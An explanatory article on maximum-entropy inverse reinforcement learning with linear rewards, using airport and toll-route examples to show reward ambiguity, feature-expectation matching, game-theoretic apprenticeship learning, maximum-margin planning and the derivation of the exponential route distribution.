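# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards: what it guarantees and where it stops

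## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method that uses records of what people do to infer what they want. It takes a set of recorded decisions, such as the routes that taxi drivers took through a city, and a list of measurable features the drivers may care about, such as miles of motorway and number of tolls. It assigns a weight to each feature, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every route a driver might take. Many sets of weights usually fit the same records, so the method chooses the most random distribution over routes that matches the drivers' average for each feature.

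In the literature, the "expert" is the person or agent whose behaviour is recorded, and that behaviour need not be the best possible. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed only that the expert tries to do well, "without necessarily succeeding".

### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone making a series of choices that affect what happens next. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a starting state, a reward and a discount factor. For a driver crossing a city, the state is the stretch of road the car is on and the action is the turn at the next junction. The reward is a number for each stretch, usually negative because driving takes time and money. "Markov" means that what happens next depends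 only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. This network is deterministic because a given turn always leads to the same road. In a stochastic environment, the outcome of an action also depends on chance, as when a robot's wheels slip.

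A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions, such as one taxi trip. The policy and the environment together fix how likely each trajectory is. Writing τ for the trajectory, π for the policy, and s and a for the successive states and actions:

P(τ) = P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

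Suppose a driver at the station takes the motorway ramp with probability 0.7 and, once on the motorway, leaves at the airport exit with probability 0.9. If those are the only choices on the way and the road network is deterministic, this route has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

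return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. A taxi trip ends at its destination, so γ can be 1 in that case. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and there may be several optimal policies.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for a good policy. In the classical form of the inverse problem, the learner is given everything about the decision process except the reward, along with some of the expert's trajectories, and looks for a reward that explains them.

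### Why anyone wants the reward

Copying a driver from their records is simpler than inferring the driver's reward. Behavioural cloning does this by training a model to predict the driver's action from the state. It does not need access to the environment, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whereas inferring a reward does.

Inferring a reward takes more work than copying behaviour, and the main reason to do it is that the reward can still be used when conditions change. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. If the robot learns that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear nowhere in the data, whereas copying the expert's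 turns would give it no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that even a small change in how noisy the environment is can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward as valid as before.

A second reason is that people find rewards hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng listed what a motorway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, avoiding frequent lane changes, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although both could drive, neither believed he could confidently say how much weight each factor should get. They reported that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

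Sometimes the goal is to learn the preferences themselves. Economists estimate them to predict how people would respond to a policy with no close precedent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work on Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data contain little variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what those buyers would do under other rates. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

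All of these uses require the inferred reward to be close enough to the expert's to remain valid in the new conditions. This requirement may not be met, because two rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

### Features and linear rewards

A reward that could take any value on each of 300,000 road segments would be hopeless to estimate from a few thousand trips. The standard remedy is to describe each state, or each state and action, by a short list of features: numbers that the designer fixes before any learning takes place. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 of them, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features,

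r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a),

or θ · f(s, a) for short. The features f are known and only the weights θ (theta) are unknown.

Because the same weights apply at every step, they factor out of the sum over a trajectory. Leaving discounting aside, the reward of a whole trajectory is

R(τ) = θ · f(s₀, a₀) + θ · f(s₁, a₁) + … = θ · f(τ),

where f(τ) is the list of feature totals along the way. (With discounting, the totals are discounted in the same manner.) So two routes with the same totals have the same reward, whatever order the roads come in. The model also charges the tenth mile of motorway at the same rate as the first, unless the designer adds a feature that tells them apart.

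A driver can take two routes to the airport. One has 10 miles of motorway, 2 miles of city street and 1 toll. The other is 9 miles of city street with no toll. If the driver's reward weights are −1 per motorway mile, −2 per street mile and −3 per toll, the motorway route has a total reward of −10 − 4 − 3 = −17 and the street route has −18, so the driver takes the motorway.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

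In the inverse problem, the driver takes the motorway route every time, and the learner has to infer the weights from that behaviour. All four sets of weights below make the motorway route optimal.

| Weights (motorway mile, street mile, toll) | Motorway route | Street route |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −3 | −17 | −18 |
| −2, −4, −6 | −34 | −36 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row doubles the weights in the first. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the routes rank, so an optimal driver behaves the same way. The third row describes someone who likes paying tolls and is indifferent to everything else. The fourth describes someone with no preferences, for whom every route and every policy is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues call this all-zero solution a degeneracy, but it meets the requirement as stated.

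More data of the same kind would not remove it. Each time the driver picks one route over another, the learner obtains one inequality,

θ · (f(chosen) − f(rejected)) ≥ 0,

which in the example comes to 10θ₁ − 7θ₂ + θ₃ ≥ 0. Further choices add further inequalities and can eliminate the toll enthusiast. They cannot eliminate θ = 0, which satisfies all of them with equality, and they cannot fix the scale, since doubling θ never breaks an inequality of this form.

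Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) separates differences between rewards that never change the optimal policy, such as scale, from those that do, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. The second kind causes problems. If no road in the driver's city involves a ferry, the records are compatible with any weight on ferry crossings, and a wrong weight would show up only when the learned reward is used in a city with ferries.

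Variation in real behaviour is a further difficulty. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on eight mornings and the streets on two. If the driver is optimal every morning, the two routes must have exactly equal reward, which does not explain the eight-to-two split. With many drivers and many routes, the all-zero reward may be the only one that makes every recorded trip optimal. The model therefore has to allow for imperfect or variable choice.

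### Choosing among the candidates

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, favoured the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) kept all the candidate rewards and used Bayes' rule to compute each one's probability from prior knowledge and the expert's actions. The maximum-entropy approach selects the reward weights whose predicted behaviour is as random as possible while matching the expert's average feature totals.

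The Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods are easy to confuse because both involve a probability distribution. The Bayesian method infers a distribution over reward functions. The maximum-entropy method has one set of weights and a distribution over trajectories, so the uncertainty is about which route the driver will take. Gammelli and colleagues introduce the maximum-entropy method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but their formulas correctly give a distribution over trajectories.

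"Random" here has an exact meaning. The Shannon entropy of a distribution P is the expected value of −log P:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A driver who splits trips evenly between two routes has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. One who takes the motorway 90% of the time has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits, and one who always takes it has none. Most papers in this field use natural logarithms, which multiply all these figures by about 0.69 and change nothing else. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe the distribution with the highest entropy as "the least committed" one consistent with the known constraints.

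### A short history

Researchers studied this problem before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman studied which cost functions make a given controller optimal, and in 1987 John Rust estimated preferences from sequences of economic decisions, using equations that closely resemble those of the maximum-entropy method. The machine-learning work began with Ng and Russell, who in 2000 characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng stopped trying to recover the expert's reward and showed that a learner who matches the expert's average features performs about as well as the expert. Many policies match the same averages, so in 2008 Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy to pick one. Their 2010 paper reworked the method for environments where actions have random outcomes.

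These early papers use entropy mainly to break ties, whereas much of the recent statistical work treats it as part of what the expert maximises. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) formally assumes that each agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Under such a model the scale of the reward begins to matter, because larger reward weights make the expert choose the best option more reliably. A smaller bonus has the same effect, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) fixes the weight on the bonus, the temperature, at 1. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward and bounds the error of estimating it from a finite sample. For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that the excess error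 of the fitted model shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Earlier bounds gave a rate of 1/√n, at which a hundred times as much data cuts the error only tenfold.

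## Matching average features, and what that guarantees

Many sets of weights fit a driver's records, but a learner does not need to know which set is right to do as well as the driver. It only needs to match the driver's average feature totals. The maximum-entropy method uses this result from Abbeel and Ng unchanged.

### Feature expectations

The feature expectation of a policy π is the average total of each feature over the trajectories that the policy produces, with later steps discounted as before:

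μ(π) = E[f(s₀, a₀) + γf(s₁, a₁) + γ²f(s₂, a₂) + …]

This is a list of k numbers, one for each feature. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) calls the name "somewhat misleading" because it is short for expected, cumulative, discounted feature values.

Take the driver who goes to the airport by motorway on eight mornings out of ten and by city streets on the other two. Listing motorway miles, street miles and tolls in that order, and leaving discounting aside, the driver's feature expectation is

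0.8 × (10, 2, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 9, 0) = (8, 3.4, 0.8).

In this literature a policy is consistent with the expert data if its feature expectation equals the expert's. It need not use the same roads, and the expert need not be optimal. Suppose the city has two more routes to the airport, one over a toll bridge and one along a bypass. A learner who never takes the street route can still match the driver exactly:

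| Route | Motorway miles | Street miles | Tolls | Driver's share of trips | Learner's share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Street | 0 | 9 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Bridge | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| Bypass | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Average, driver | 8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | | |
| Average, learner | 8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | | |

### Why equal averages give equal reward

Let the true reward be linear, with unknown weights θ. The return of a trajectory τ is then θ · f(τ), where f(τ) is its list of discounted feature totals. The expected return of any policy π is

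E[θ · f(τ)]

= θ · E[f(τ)], because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages,

= θ · μ(π), by the definition of μ.

If μ(π) equals the expert's feature expectation μ(π_E), then θ · μ(π) = θ · μ(π_E) for every θ, including the true one, even if it is unknown. With the weights (−1, −2, −3) from the earlier example, the feature averages in the table give both the driver and the learner an average reward of −8 − 6.8 − 2.4 = −17.2. If the driver instead enjoys tolls and cares about nothing else, with weights (0, 0, 1), both get 0.8.

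The argument doesn't require the driver to choose well. Under the first set of weights, the best route is the bypass, at −16, but the driver never takes it. The driver therefore does worse than the bypass by 1.2 per trip, and so does the learner, because it matches the driver's average features.

### When the match is only approximate

A learner will rarely match the averages exactly. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their lengths, limits the damage:

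|θ · μ(π) − θ · μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 and a mismatch of length ε changes expected reward by at most ε. Suppose a learner drives on average 0.3 more motorway miles and 0.4 fewer street miles than the expert. The mismatch has length 0.5 and the weights (−1, −2, −3) have length 3.74, so the bound is 1.87. The learner's expected reward is actually 0.5 higher than the expert's. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) instead bounds the difference by the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute mismatches, which here is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

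The bound is loose for these weights, but no smaller bound would hold for all weights. If the learner's averages differ from the expert's by d, and the true θ has length 1 and points opposite to d, the learner falls short by ‖d‖, the whole mismatch. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) uses this to show that minimising the worst-case loss over all weights of length at most 1 is the same problem as minimising the mismatch.

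Matching is therefore both necessary and sufficient if the guarantee has to hold for every θ. Ziebart and colleagues credit both results to Abbeel and Ng, whose 2004 conference paper proves only that matching is sufficient. For a single known θ, matching is not necessary. For example, a learner who always takes the bypass earns −16, which is more than the driver earns, without matching the driver's average features.

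### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee requires the true reward to be linear in these features. If the driver also hates speed bumps, and only the bypass has them, the learner in the table will do worse than the driver despite matching all three averages. The shortfall stays small if the features miss only a small part of the reward.

The guarantee also requires the learner to act in the environment where the expert acted, or in one that works the same way. Suppose a street closure adds 6 street miles to the bridge route. The driver never takes that route and still averages −17.2, but the learner takes it on a fifth of trips and now averages −19.6. Planning a new policy from the learned weights might help, but the guarantee covers only the learner's original policy, not the weights.

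Abbeel and Ng match features on average over the starting states, so a learner can do worse than the expert from some starting states and make up for it from others. Gammelli and colleagues aim for a close match from every starting state.

The argument is only about expected reward. Under the weights used above, the driver's trips score −17 or −18, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while the learner's range from −16 to −19, with a standard deviation of about 1. A passenger with a flight to catch might well prefer the driver, whose trips vary less. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use a stronger requirement, that the learner reproduce the expert's whole distribution of returns. They measure the error by the area between the two cumulative distributions. If this error is ε, the average returns also differ by at most ε.

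The stronger requirement needs a policy that depends on more than the current state and the time. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step problem, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, in which every policy limited to those two inputs produces a distribution that differs from the expert's by at least 0.5. Adding the reward collected so far as a third input is enough, just as a driver might take fewer risks once the trip is going well. But the learner then has to know the reward to track that total, and most of their results assume that it does.

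The last premise is that both feature expectations are known. The learner can only estimate the expert's by averaging over the recorded trips, which introduces sampling error, and it needs the transition probabilities or a simulator to compute its own. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to manage without being given either of these. They estimate the transitions from the expert's trajectories and treat every state and action that the expert seldom visited as leading to a dead end. This adds only a small error if there are enough trajectories, but the number needed grows with the cube of the number of states, which rules out the method for a road network the size of Pittsburgh's.

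### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng start from an arbitrary policy. In each round, they look for the weights θ, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. They then compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and repeat. The search stops when the largest margin is at most ε, which means that for every permitted θ, some policy in the collection scores no more than ε below the expert.

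The simpler version, the projection method, tracks one point, which is the average features of the mixture of policies built so far. The new weights are the expert's average features minus that point. The learner plans a policy for those weights, then moves the point along the line towards that policy's average features, stopping where it is closest to the expert's.

In the airport example, suppose the learner starts by always taking the streets, which gives averages of (0, 9, 0). Subtracting these from the driver's averages of (8, 3.4, 0.8) gives weights of (8, −5.6, 0.8). The best route under these weights is the motorway, whose features are (10, 2, 1). The line from (0, 9, 0) to (10, 2, 1) passes through the driver's averages four fifths of the way along, so after one round the learner can match them exactly by taking the motorway on 80% of trips and the streets on 20%.

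The weights that produced this match assign positive reward to every mile of motorway and every toll, so they are useless as a description of someone who dislikes both. The performance guarantee still holds.

Their first theorem says that with k features, each between 0 and 1, both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

A second theorem extends the result to averages estimated from a finite number of trajectories. Zahavy and colleagues later recognised the projection method as a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a convex set. A known improvement to that algorithm also takes weight away from policies that turned out to be unhelpful. This reduces the number of rounds to the order of log(1/ε), although the constant depends on the geometry of the problem.

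Abbeel and Ng tried the method on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies broadly reproduced each style. In the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the learner. The other averages were further apart, and the human spent 47% of the time in the middle lane while the learner spent 32%. Abbeel and Ng picked one policy from the collection by eye instead of computing the matching mixture, so the experiment shows that the search finds policies of the right kind but doesn't test the theorem.

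### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire objected that a learner who matches the expert will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". Their remedy uses the designer's knowledge of whether each feature is good or bad. Designers often have this knowledge without needing data, for example that collisions are undesirable.

They write every feature so that more of it is better, for example by counting a toll as −1, and assume that the true weights are never negative and sum to 1. They then set up a game. The learner picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert, and the learner tries to make that worst case as good as possible:

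v* = max over π of min over θ of [θ · μ(π) − θ · μ(π_E)]

The opponent's best response to the learner's policy is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert. So v* is the largest amount by which a learner can beat the expert on every feature at once. It is never negative, because the learner could copy the expert and score zero.

For the driver in the table, v* is zero because no mixture of the four routes cuts motorway miles, street miles and tolls at once. A second driver takes the motorway but misses the exit every morning, and so uses 11 motorway miles, 3 street miles and 2 tolls. A learner who takes the ordinary motorway route saves one motorway mile, one street mile and one toll, so v* is 1. The learner does better than this driver whatever the driver's costs are, whereas matching the driver's average features exactly would have reproduced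 the missed exit.

To solve the game, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights on all features. In each round, they compute the best policy for the current weights, then shift weight towards the features on which that policy lags behind the expert. At the end, the learner picks one of these policies uniformly at random. They prove that its expected reward is at least the expert's plus v* minus ε.

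| | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted weights | any signs; sizes sum to at most 1 | none negative; sum to 1 |
| Guarantee | within ε of the expert, in either direction | at least the expert's reward + v* − ε |
| Rounds, as the number of features k grows | order of k ln k | order of ln k |

The second guarantee can improve on the first only because it assumes the signs of the reward weights are known. A designer who is unsure of a weight's sign can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the opponent can again choose weights in any direction, so v* is zero and the learner goes back to matching the expert's average features.

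Syed and Schapire compared their game method with Abbeel and Ng's projection method in a driving simulator. One bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection method reproduced those figures exactly, while the game method produced medium-speed driving with no collisions or off-road events. The game method gave the same result with no expert at all, so the good driving came from the designer's signs, with no visible contribution from the demonstrations. Demonstrations from a fast expert who was indifferent to collisions did contribute, because the learner kept that expert's speed while cutting collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

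This is an improvement if the goal is a safe car, but it can be a mistake when trying to learn what the driver wants, because a driver who wants to hit cars violates the assumption about signs and the guarantee no longer applies.

Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, describes imitation in general as a game between a learner and an opponent who looks for differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, and includes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as one case. In that analysis, the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length for behavioural cloning, but only in proportion to the length for methods that compare the learner's own trajectories with the expert's.

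### Why the learner has to randomise

No single route has 0.8 tolls, so a learner must mix routes to match a driver who averages 0.8 tolls per trip. Abbeel and Ng do this by drawing one policy at the start of each trip and following it to the end. Mixing is necessary when the expert's averages lie between those of the available deterministic policies, as they usually do with several drivers or one inconsistent driver. Ziebart and colleagues say that suboptimal behaviour requires such mixtures, which is slightly too strong, because a learner can match a driver who takes the same bad route every day by always taking that route.

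A mixture of policies is an odd description of a person, who presumably doesn't pick one policy at random and stick to it. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that a single policy with random actions can always replace the mixture. In each state, the new policy takes each action as often as the mixture does on its visits to that state, with later visits discounted. The feature expectations stay the same, although the spread of returns may change. Syed and colleagues also solved Syed and Schapire's game directly as a linear program, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments.

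### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, took a different approach, which has trouble with exactly this kind of variation. They look for weights under which each demonstrated route beats every alternative, and beats very different alternatives by more than similar ones. For a recorded trip i and any alternative route τ, they require

θ · f(trip i) + slackᵢ ≥ θ · f(τ) + L(τ, trip i).

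The loss L measures how far τ departs from the recorded trip, for instance by counting the road segments in τ that the driver did not use. The slack is a nonnegative number that allows a trip to violate the requirement. The method chooses θ to minimise a combination of the total slack and the squared length of θ. Without the margin L, the all-zero reward would satisfy every requirement with zero slack.

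Apply this to the ten airport trips, with only the motorway and street routes open and the same loss L between them in either direction. Let m be the reward of the motorway route minus that of the street route. Eight trips require m ≥ L and two require m ≤ −L, which is impossible. For m between −L and L, the total slack is

8(L − m) + 2(L + m) = 10L − 6m,

so the method makes m positive and the planner sends every trip by motorway. The minority route disappears. The planner's averages are (10, 2, 1) instead of (8, 3.4, 0.8), and if the driver's only concern is tolls, the planner does worse than the driver. With five trips each way the slack comes to 10L whatever m is, the smallest θ wins, and the all-zero reward is back.

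Ziebart and colleagues make this criticism in general terms, saying that the method suffers when no single reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ratliff and colleagues, however, wanted a planner that imitates a designer's chosen path and carries over to new maps with new destinations, and they were agnostic about whether any true reward lay behind the path. In one test they drew a single example path on a satellite image. When the path followed the road, the planner also followed the road on a part of the map it had not seen, and when the path kept to the trees, so did the planner. The conflict described above arises with thousands of taxi trips but not with one path that a designer draws deliberately.

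### Many policies match

Feature matching can be applied to the taxi trips, but too many different mixes of routes satisfy it. In the airport example, for any t between 0 and 20, sending 80 − t per cent of trips by motorway, 20 − t by street, t over the bridge and t along the bypass gives the averages (8, 3.4, 0.8). The driver's own habits are the case t = 0, and the learner in the table has t = 20.

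The number of free choices grows quickly with the size of the problem. In Ziebart and colleagues' model of Pittsburgh, matching imposes 22 equations, one for each feature. Requiring cars that enter a road segment to leave it adds about 300,000 more. The model has 900,000 turn frequencies to determine, so these equations leave roughly 600,000 of them free, except that none can be negative. The answer is unique only in special cases, such as when a driver always takes the motorway. No other mixture of routes can match that driver's average because no other route has 10 motorway miles.

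All the matching policies have the same expected reward under every linear reward, so the performance guarantee gives no basis for choosing among them. But they make very different predictions about the driver. Depending on t, the driver could never use the bridge or use it on one trip in five. Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing a policy. The projection method found t = 0 because it started from the street route. If it had started from the bypass, it would have returned a mixture that includes the bypass.

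## Using maximum entropy to choose among consistent rewards

Many probability distributions over routes match a driver's average features, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. The same calculation produces reward weights. It is exact for deterministic environments such as road networks. When actions have random outcomes, the method needs a different definition of entropy.

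### Three routes and one feature

Suppose three routes to work have 0, 1 and 2 tolls and are otherwise alike, and a driver pays 0.6 tolls per trip on average. If the driver takes the two-toll route on a fraction t of trips, they must take the one-toll route on a fraction 0.6 − 2t and the free route on a fraction 0.4 + t. Any t from 0 to 0.3 is consistent with the average.

| t | Free route | One toll | Two tolls | Entropy (bits) |
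|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 1.36 |
| 0.154 | 0.554 | 0.292 | 0.154 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.88 |

Setting the derivative of the entropy to zero gives (0.6 − 2t)² = t(0.4 + t), and the solution in range is t ≈ 0.154. The square of the one-toll probability equals the product of the other two, so each extra toll multiplies the probability by the same factor: 0.292/0.554 and 0.154/0.292 are both about 0.527. The probability of a route is proportional to 0.527 raised to the number of tolls, or exp(−0.64 × tolls), where −0.64 is the reward weight of a toll.

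### Where the exponential comes from

The constant factor appears with any number of routes and features. Write P(τ) for the probability of route τ, f(τ) for its feature totals and f̄ for the expert's average totals. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

The standard tool for this is the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective after multiplying it by an unknown number, its Lagrange multiplier. The list θ holds one multiplier for each feature, and λ is the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

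L = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) × exp(λ − 1). The last factor is the same for every route and only makes the probabilities sum to 1, so

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)) over all routes τ′.

The original problem contained no reward, but θ · f(τ) is a weighted sum of feature totals, which is the form of a linear reward for a whole route. If we treat it as the reward, the multipliers θ are the reward weights. Routes with equal rewards are then equally likely, and a route with one more unit of reward than another is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The distribution also determines a policy, because the probability of a turn is the share of the total exponential weight that belongs to routes beginning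 with that turn. Choosing the multipliers therefore determines both the reward and the policy.

Entropy is strictly concave, so only one matching distribution attains the maximum. The exponential form holds only if the expert's average lies strictly inside the range that the routes allow. For a driver who never pays a toll, the only matching distribution puts every trip on the free route, and the toll weight diverges to minus infinity.

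Z(θ) must also be finite, but in a network with loops it can be infinite even when every lap has a negative reward. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks, with a reward of −0.5 per lap. There are 2ᵏ ways to drive k laps, each with weight exp(−0.5k), so together they contribute about 1.21ᵏ, and the sum over k is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues point out that Z(θ) can diverge this way, but not at the entropy-maximising weights when the recorded trips all end after finitely many steps.

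### What the rule excludes

The exponential model rules out the all-zero reward, θ = 0, which was consistent with any behavior when the only requirement was that the driver's choices be optimal. With θ = 0, the three routes are equally likely and the average is 1 toll per trip, but the driver pays 0.6. Doubling the weight to −1.28 also fails because the average drops to 0.32. The scale of the reward is now fixed because it affects how often the driver takes each route, whereas under optimal choice only the ranking of the routes matters.

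A maximum-entropy model also allows for imperfect choices without contradiction. Gleave and Toyer note that it gives some probability to any set of demonstrations, even one that no non-trivial reward would make optimal.

The rule also picks a single mixture in the airport example, where a range of mixtures matched the driver's averages. The entropy is highest with 64% of trips by motorway, 4% by street, 16% over the bridge and 16% along the bypass. The driver used only the motorway and the streets, so the maximum-entropy distribution puts about a third of trips on routes the driver never took.

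In that example, the weights are less certain than the distribution. On all four airport routes, twice the motorway miles plus three times the street miles plus the tolls comes to 27. Adding 2, 3 and 1 to the three weights therefore raises every route's reward by 27 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Weights of (−1.10, −2.00, −0.20) and (0.90, 1.00, 0.80) give identical predictions, though the first set describes a driver who dislikes motorway miles, street miles and tolls, and the second a driver who enjoys them all. Maximum entropy determines a single set of weights only if no weighted combination of the features has the same total on every route.

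### Why choose the most random distribution?

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle in 1957, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, as a way to assign probabilities from partial knowledge. He called the resulting estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Ziebart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to routes. Any other matching distribution may favour some routes without any basis in the features. In the toll example, choosing t = 0 would assume that the driver never takes the two-toll route, and an average of 0.6 is no evidence for that.

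Being "noncommittal" is a vague virtue, and philosophers and statisticians have long disputed it. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) describe a more exact justification, which they trace back at least to Flemming Topsøe's work in 1979. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the driver averages 0.6 tolls, and must announce a probability for each route before the driver sets out. The forecaster's penalty, called the log loss, is −log₂ of the probability given to the route the driver takes. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 50%, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

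With the maximum-entropy forecast, the penalty is 0.852 bits if the driver takes the free route, 1.776 for one toll and 2.699 for two. Each toll adds the same 0.924 bits, so the expected penalty depends only on the average number of tolls:

0.852 + 0.924 × 0.6 ≈ 1.41 bits

The maximum-entropy forecast has an expected log loss of 1.41 bits whichever matching distribution the driver follows. No other forecast can guarantee a loss this low, because the driver might follow the maximum-entropy distribution itself, and expected log loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution. For example, the forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) also averages 0.6 tolls, but its expected log loss is 1.70 bits if the driver takes the free route on 70% of trips and the two-toll route on 30%.

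The proof works for any list of features, because −log P(τ) = log Z(θ) − θ · f(τ), and the average of the right-hand side depends only on the average features. Grünwald and Dawid decline to recommend maximum entropy on the basis of this result. They warn that every worst-case rule has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. The result is also specific to log loss, which suits data compression and some kinds of betting. A forecaster who faces a different loss should maximise a different kind of entropy.

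The chosen reward may still differ from the driver's own. The worst-case result limits the loss from predicting routes from averages, but not the error in the weights. Suppose the driver really takes the free route on 40% of trips and the one-toll route on 60%, and would never pay two tolls. The average is still 0.6 and the fitted weight is still −0.64, so the model sends 15% of trips along the two-toll route. The recorded route frequencies would reveal the mistake, but the fit uses only the average number of tolls. Jaynes accepted this consequence for physics, where he considered maximum-entropy results the best estimates from the available information whether or not they agreed with experiment.

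*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula from an assumption about people. It assumes that a person knows the reward and accepts an expected reward that falls short of the best possible by some tolerated amount. The most random behaviour within this tolerance again has probabilities exponential in the reward, and it concentrates on the best options as the tolerance shrinks. Here the randomness is in the person's behaviour, while in Jaynes's argument it represents what the observer does not know. If people do choose this way, which is an empirical question, there is good reason to call θ a reward.

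### One reward and a distribution over routes

The entropy in these formulas is over routes, not rewards, although *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) refers to finding the "most non-committal reward function". In the toll example, the method returns a single weight, −0.64, whether the average of 0.6 comes from five trips or 500.

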